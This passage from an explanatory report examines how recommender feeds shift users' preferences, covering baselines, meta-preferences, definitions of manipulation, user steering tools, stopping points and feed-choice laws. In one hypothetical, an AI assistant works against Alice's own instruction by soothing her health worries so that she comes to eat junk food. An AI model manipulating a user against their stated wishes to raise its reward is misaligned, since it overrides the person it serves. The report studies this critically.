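Every method that limits change needs a baseline, and a company that did run such a trial would still have to choose one. Bob's case shows how much depends on it. He starts out disliking conspiracy videos, and the system can either convert him or leave him alone. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues works out what a system would do if it maximised his satisfaction by different standards:

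| Whose preferences count | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | The system leaves him alone |
| Those he would have had without the system | The system leaves him alone |
| Those he has at each moment, over three or more steps | The system converts him |
| Those he has at the end | The system converts him, even with a horizon of one step |
| Every set he could come to have | The system leaves him alone |

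Using Bob's starting preferences as the standard could lead the system to keep him from changing, although the standard seems right because it favours leaving him alone. If he already believed in conspiracies when he started using the system, it would keep showing him conspiracy videos and try to win him back if he lost interest. The paper calls this lock-in. Updating the system's record of his preferences might not help, because after watching nothing but conspiracy videos, Bob would ask for more of them.

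Suppose the same numbers described videos that get Bob to take up running, and that he hates the first run but comes to love the rest. Most people would now want the system to persuade him, but the standards that protected him from conspiracy theories would prevent it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics sometimes can't determine the right standard, so someone has to decide what kind of change it is.

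Serving the preferences users start with does not even guarantee that a system will leave their tastes alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. A system that served this preference would push him to become a poet and keep him at it even after he had come to hate it.

Comparing people with how they would have changed anyway allows for ordinary changes, such as a new interest that comes with a new job. The 2022 study used a feed of random items as this baseline because it was practical, but it is a poor substitute. A random feed still shapes people, as the simulated news feed showed, and if most uploads are clickbait, so is most of the feed. The study's ideal baseline was a person who could see everything on offer and choose freely, but nobody can collect data on such a person. Even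 a perfect estimate would only describe how people change when left to themselves, which is not always for the better, and a system held to it could never help anyone do better than that.

The most cautious standard in the table requires a system to leave a person at least as well off as they would be without it, judged by every set of preferences they might come to have. This rules out harm to any version of the user, but it also rules out nearly everything else, because in many situations some possible version of the user would object to whatever the system did. Kanwal and Tran (2026) complain in *Constructive Alignment* that the standard would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is too conservative for many uses, but add that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, its makers might reconsider whether to build it.

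### Wishes about one's own wishes

People have preferences about their own tastes, which Ashton and Franklin (2022) call meta-preferences in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. These might settle which changes to allow. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them because so much good food contains them. A feed that got him to like mushrooms would change his preferences in a way he wants.

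Ashton and Franklin object that neither the causal-path method nor the penalty method distinguishes welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A penalty for moving away from initial tastes would discourage the mushroom recipes as much as the betting clips. They propose that a system should predict how an item would change someone and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classification warns people about what they are going to see. The predictive model in the 2022 penalty study is a step towards such forecasts, at least for simulated users.

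Meta-preferences seem to be more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a burger bar changes what a person wants for lunch more easily than it changes their wish to be healthy. But meta-preferences can change, and Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could try to change them directly. It could get consent to almost anything by first changing what the person would consent to. Ashton and Franklin do not know how easy this would be, and no experiment on feeds appears to have tested it.

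Many people would object to a system that tried to change them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others distrusted the motives of the system's builders. They objected to open advocacy, and reordering videos in a feed is not obviously a form of it. It is not known how many of the other respondents would welcome being changed.

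### When influence becomes manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws the usual line between persuasion, which can work through reasons a person is able to weigh, and manipulation, which often works covertly or exploits weaknesses in people's judgment. Feeds are hard to place on either side because they choose what comes next and rarely give reasons or lie.

The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues breaks the idea of manipulation into four parts:

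- *Incentive:* influencing the person would raise the system's reward.
- *Intent:* the system acts on that incentive through something that can be understood as planning, which implies nothing about consciousness.
- *Covertness:* the person does not know how the system is trying to influence them.
- *Harm:* the influence leaves the person worse off than they would have been without it.

Incentive, intent, covertness and harm each have problems as tests for manipulation. A system can have an incentive to influence people and never act on it, or influence them by accident without one. Researchers do not agree on how to detect intent in software. Most feeds might count as covert because almost nobody understands how they work, while Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise,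 which again raises the problem of choosing a baseline.

The myopic feed that narrowed a viewer's interests to gardening shows why the parts need separating. It had no plan and got no reward for changing her, so it would not count as manipulative under most definitions, but she still lost her interest in cycling. The short-horizon and causal-path remedies work on incentives, so they would not have affected that feed. A penalty on preference shift would at least have registered the change, whatever its cause.

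### Changes that people enjoy and endorse

If someone enjoys a new taste and is glad to have it, the change may seem to need no defence. People often acquire tastes from friends, teachers and advertisements, and they usually trust their present judgement over their past judgement. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is natural, and unavoidable in any system people use for long. On this view, a penalty on change would mostly keep people from discovering things they would have loved, because of a decision made by engineers who will never meet them.

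But the system may have produced both the new taste and the user's gladness about it. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables, and Alice eventually eats burgers without guilt. Her satisfaction is real and she endorses what the assistant did, but she would have been horrified by it when she gave the original instruction.

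Kanwal and Tran require more than endorsement. They would let a system serve people's wellbeing only within several limits. One is that people looking back at the end should not much regret the path they took. Others restrict how far a system may move people compared with a baseline policy, and how much conflict it may create between what they want now and what they value in the long run. Alice would pass the regret test, and she has less inner conflict than when she started because her values have given way to her habits. Only a limit on the amount or means of influence would rule out the assistant's behaviour. The framework is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and it leaves open how much influence is too much.

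Unlike the new guitarist, Alice had said beforehand that she did not want this to happen, which a company could check. When a system works against people's stated wishes about how they change, their later approval does little to justify it. Most feed users have stated no such wish, but a company could still describe the change to similar users whom it had randomly kept on a different ranking, and ask whether they would want it. The new ranking could not have shaped their answers. However, they would not have experienced the change, and people who have never played the guitar may not know what they are turning down.

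## User controls, stopping points and legal opt-outs

The remedies in the previous section require engineers to decide which version of a user's preferences counts. Companies can instead leave the ranking model alone and give users more control. Users might describe in words what they want the feed to show, set up interruptions that make it easier to stop, or turn personalisation off.

### Asking for a different feed

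On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people can write a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the examples of asking for more posts during a live NBA game, or fewer about a television show the user hasn't caught up with. Other people can repost a request to try it on their own feeds. Each request lasts up to three days and refines the feed without replacing it, according to Social Media Today. Meta's *User Control* also lists "Your Algorithm", a tool in which people enter topics directly, and custom Threads feeds about chosen topics or people. OpenAI's Sora also took plain-language requests until it closed. Meta does not appear to have published how many people use these tools.

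A user's instruction can stop drift by fixing something the ranking would otherwise change. In the earlier gardening example, the viewer's tastes narrowed unless the feed was split evenly between gardening and cycling. Ranking by expected clicks would not produce that split, but she could ask for it.

*PILOT* (2025) describes a research system that turns such requests into rules. A language model interprets what the user typed, suggests related terms and proposes rules, which take effect only if the user accepts them. The user can therefore see how the system has understood the request and correct any mistakes. In the study, a separate ranking program applied the rules, so the language model never scored or reordered posts. In one version, users can also choose to match posts by inferred topic, so a rule about growing fruit could catch a post on pruning pears that never contains the word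 "fruit".

### From a sentence to a new ranking

Take the viewer from the first section, whose feed ranked a demand to fine dog owners above a guide to pruning an apple tree. Suppose she writes: "More about growing fruit, and fewer arguments about what to ban." A language model might propose two rules (the numbers are invented):

- add 0.05 to the score of any post about growing fruit
- subtract 0.05 from the score of any post that calls for a ban or a fine

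She accepts both, and the system tags the two posts and adjusts their scores.

| Stage | Apple tree | Dogs in flats |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 0.0568 | 0.1372 |
| With both rules | 0.1068 | 0.0872 |
| After she replies to a few similar arguments | 0.1068 | 0.2372 |
| After the request expires | 0.0568 | 0.2872 |

The rules put the apple tree post first. But she still sees some arguments further down the feed and replies to a few of them. If that raises her predicted chance of replying to the dog post from 6% to 9%, the reply term grows by 0.15 and the dog post returns to the top while her request is still active. When the request expires, the dog post leads the apple tree post by more than it did before she wrote the request.

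Her behaviour can override her words here because both are added into the same sum. A rule that excluded every call for a ban would hold however often she replied, but it would also hide the council's notice of a hosepipe ban, which someone growing fruit would want to see. Rules like these also affect only posts the system has already gathered, so a bonus for fruit would do nothing if the system had found no posts about fruit.

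The same conflict can arise on real services. For Facebook Reels, Meta predicts, among other things, how likely a viewer is to ask for less of something. It bases this prediction partly on what the viewer has recently watched and liked, and on how well the reel's topic matches those they tend to watch. Someone who asks for fewer betting clips but watches those that appear gives the system conflicting evidence. In the TikTok test described earlier, watching often brought a rejected topic back.

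### Considered judgement in writing

Supporters of steerable feeds argue that language models finally let people filter content by their considered judgement. Like the party guest in the two-self model, who could ask the host to move the chips before sitting down, a user can write an instruction when no clip is tempting them. They can include facts that click counts don't contain, such as "I have stopped gambling". They can also express wishes about their own tastes, which the penalties on preference shift ignore. A company has to predict nearly all of its survey answers, but an instruction comes directly from the user and applies to every post.

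*Alexandria* (2025) applies this idea to values. Users choose which values a browser extension should promote or demote, and language models help re-rank their feeds accordingly. The researchers showed three language models pairs of feeds and asked which feed in each pair followed the chosen values. The models were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They could therefore often detect the re-ranking, but a language model might recognise another model's idea of "humility" more easily than the user who asked for it would.

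People also find it hard to foresee what their own rules will do, as with the hosepipe notice. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive interview that helps users find gaps in their rules. Participants significantly preferred custom feeds built with the interview on the social network Bluesky to ones built from their own unaided descriptions. This is good evidence that follow-up questions help people express what they want. The study compared two ways of writing instructions, so it does not show whether people would prefer either kind of feed to one ranked by engagement.

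Most large platforms don't let outsiders replace their ranking, although Bluesky supports custom feeds. A browser extension can reorder the posts that a website sends, but it can't change the feed in the platform's phone app, where much of the scrolling happens. App users therefore have to rely on the company's own controls, and the company decides how strongly those work and for how long. A company that earns money from viewing time has little reason to offer a control that substantially reduces it.

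Many people may also prefer a feed that follows their reactions, because they often don't know what they like until they see it. A feed based only on written requests might never have shown beginner guitar lessons to the people who came to love the guitar. One compromise is to use people's instructions to set limits and their behaviour to rank whatever falls within them.

An instruction may not reflect a person's considered judgement. Someone might ask for more basketball because they feel like it tonight, or sincerely ask for posts that insult their opponents. A request that lasts three days gives little protection against shifts in taste over months, but a permanent one can hold people to preferences they have outgrown, which is the lock-in problem from the previous section. A feed could show people their old rules from time to time and ask whether to keep them, though by then the feed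 may have influenced their answer.

### Stopping points

Time limits, reminders and pages that end interrupt the session without changing how items are chosen. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube let users set reminders or limits, but there are few public figures on how many people use them.

Suppose that, in the two-self model, the app pauses after one item in ten, at random, and each pause gives the reflective self a chance to leave. The probability that the user continues to another item on impulse then falls from p to 0.9 × p. The table shows the effect in the earlier example, in which the user wants ten items, gains 5 from them and loses 0.5 on each unwanted one.

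| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items without pauses | Unwanted items with pauses | Net benefit with pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| 1.00 | No end | 9 | 0.5 |

Pauses help most when the content is hardest to stop viewing. They also limit the harm, because even content that always caught the impulsive self would add only nine unwanted items on average. But a ranking that still maximises session length can recover some of the lost time. If it responded to the pauses by raising p from 0.75 to 0.90, the user would see 4.3 unwanted items, more than the three they saw without pauses. People can also swipe past a pause without thinking. If half the pauses fail this way, a user with p at 0.95 sees about nine unwanted items instead of six.

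Allcott and colleagues' experiment with self-set limits, covered earlier, is encouraging evidence for friction. But a reminder to stop can backfire, as the celebrity bedtime clips did, if it is itself something to watch.

Friction does little to prevent tastes from narrowing. A viewer who stops sooner each night sees fewer gardening videos, but each one still narrows her tastes as much as before, so the narrowing takes more evenings.

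Governments have become interested in friction mainly for the sake of young people. In July 2026 the British government announced plans for a midnight-to-6am social media curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026). The curfew would be voluntary, so it would mostly help teenagers who already want to stop.

Australia has kept under-16s off many social media services since December 2025. The Australian Government's *Social media minimum age update targets harmful tools* explains that new rules define the restricted services partly by their features, including endless feeds and recommender systems designed to be addictive. This could give a company that wants younger users a reason to remove those features.

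### Feeds without personalisation

Turning off personalisation can mean different things. In 2023 TikTok said its non-personalised feeds in Europe would show popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. TikTok described its chronological feeds of followed accounts and friends separately. On Facebook, people can switch to a feed of updates from friends, but to find non-personalised reels they have to use the search feature in the Feeds tab. Search is a poor substitute for a stream of videos because viewers have to know what to look for.

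A feed of popular videos breaks the link between one person's responses and what that person sees next. It does not necessarily favour better videos, because other people's engagement still determines what is popular. Creators also have little reason to change what they make if most of their audience keeps the personalised feed.

A feed of followed accounts leaves out recommended strangers, but its content depends on whom the user already follows. If most of those accounts post about gardening, the viewer in the earlier example still drifts towards gardening, only more slowly. A related problem appeared in the experiment on X, where people kept following the activists they had found through the ranking.

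Relatively few people seem to want either kind. eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch personalised recommendations off if they could. Survey answers may not match behaviour, but the share was similar in the X experiment, where about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before it began.

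The effect on total viewing is therefore likely to be modest. In the 2020 election study, chronological feeds reduced heavy users' time on the service by about a fifth. If one user in five switched and each reacted the same way, total time would fall by about 4%. This is a rough estimate, because people who choose to switch may react differently from people assigned to a feed by researchers. Not everyone who switched would be happier, since Twitter's users slightly preferred its ranked tweets overall. Lisa Harrison, a communication lecturer quoted by eNCA, expects people who opt out to find that the new feed "feels quieter than the one they left".

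How a service offers a feed without recommendations can matter as much as whether it offers one. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that a "Following" tab is of limited use if the app returns to recommendations at every visit. A lasting setting lets users decide once, on reflection, instead of having to choose again each time with tempting videos already on the screen.

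The default also matters. Suppose 20% of users would turn personalisation off, 40% would turn it on, and the rest would never touch the setting. Then 20% end up without it if it starts on, compared with 60% if it starts off. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts preferred personalisation to be off by default when Australia announced its plans.

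### What the law requires

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to provide, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that is not based on profiling. Very large online platforms are those that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests or behaviour. The first platforms had to comply from August 2023. The article does not require the option to be the default.

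New York has adopted rules, not yet in force, that restrict children from viewing feeds based on their previous likes or engagement and bar apps from sending them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). Large platforms must use outside age-checking systems, so adults will also have to prove their age. The rules carry out the 2024 SAFE for Kids Act and give parents a say in whether platforms can use these features for their children. They are due to take effect on 25 January 2027, but the trade group NetChoice has asked a federal judge to block them (*NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules*, 2026).

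Australia proposed an opt-out in September 2026 and has since given it a legal basis, but platforms do not have to offer it yet. *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) says that platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. People over 16 could choose personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). The act also requires companies to assess risks every year and flag major design changes that create new harms, such as endless scrolling (Smalley, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, 2026).

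The broader duty has a 12-month transition period. The maximum penalty for a breach is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The act lets the communications minister decide which services must offer the feed choice and how the controls will work, and the government is still consulting on those rules. The opposition had objected to the September draft partly because it left too much power with the minister, according to the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*. The opposition leader has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

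The published plan also does not specify how a service would order the posts in a feed of followed accounts. Unless the minister's rules address this, a service could show someone only posts from accounts they chose and still put those most likely to draw an angry reply at the top.
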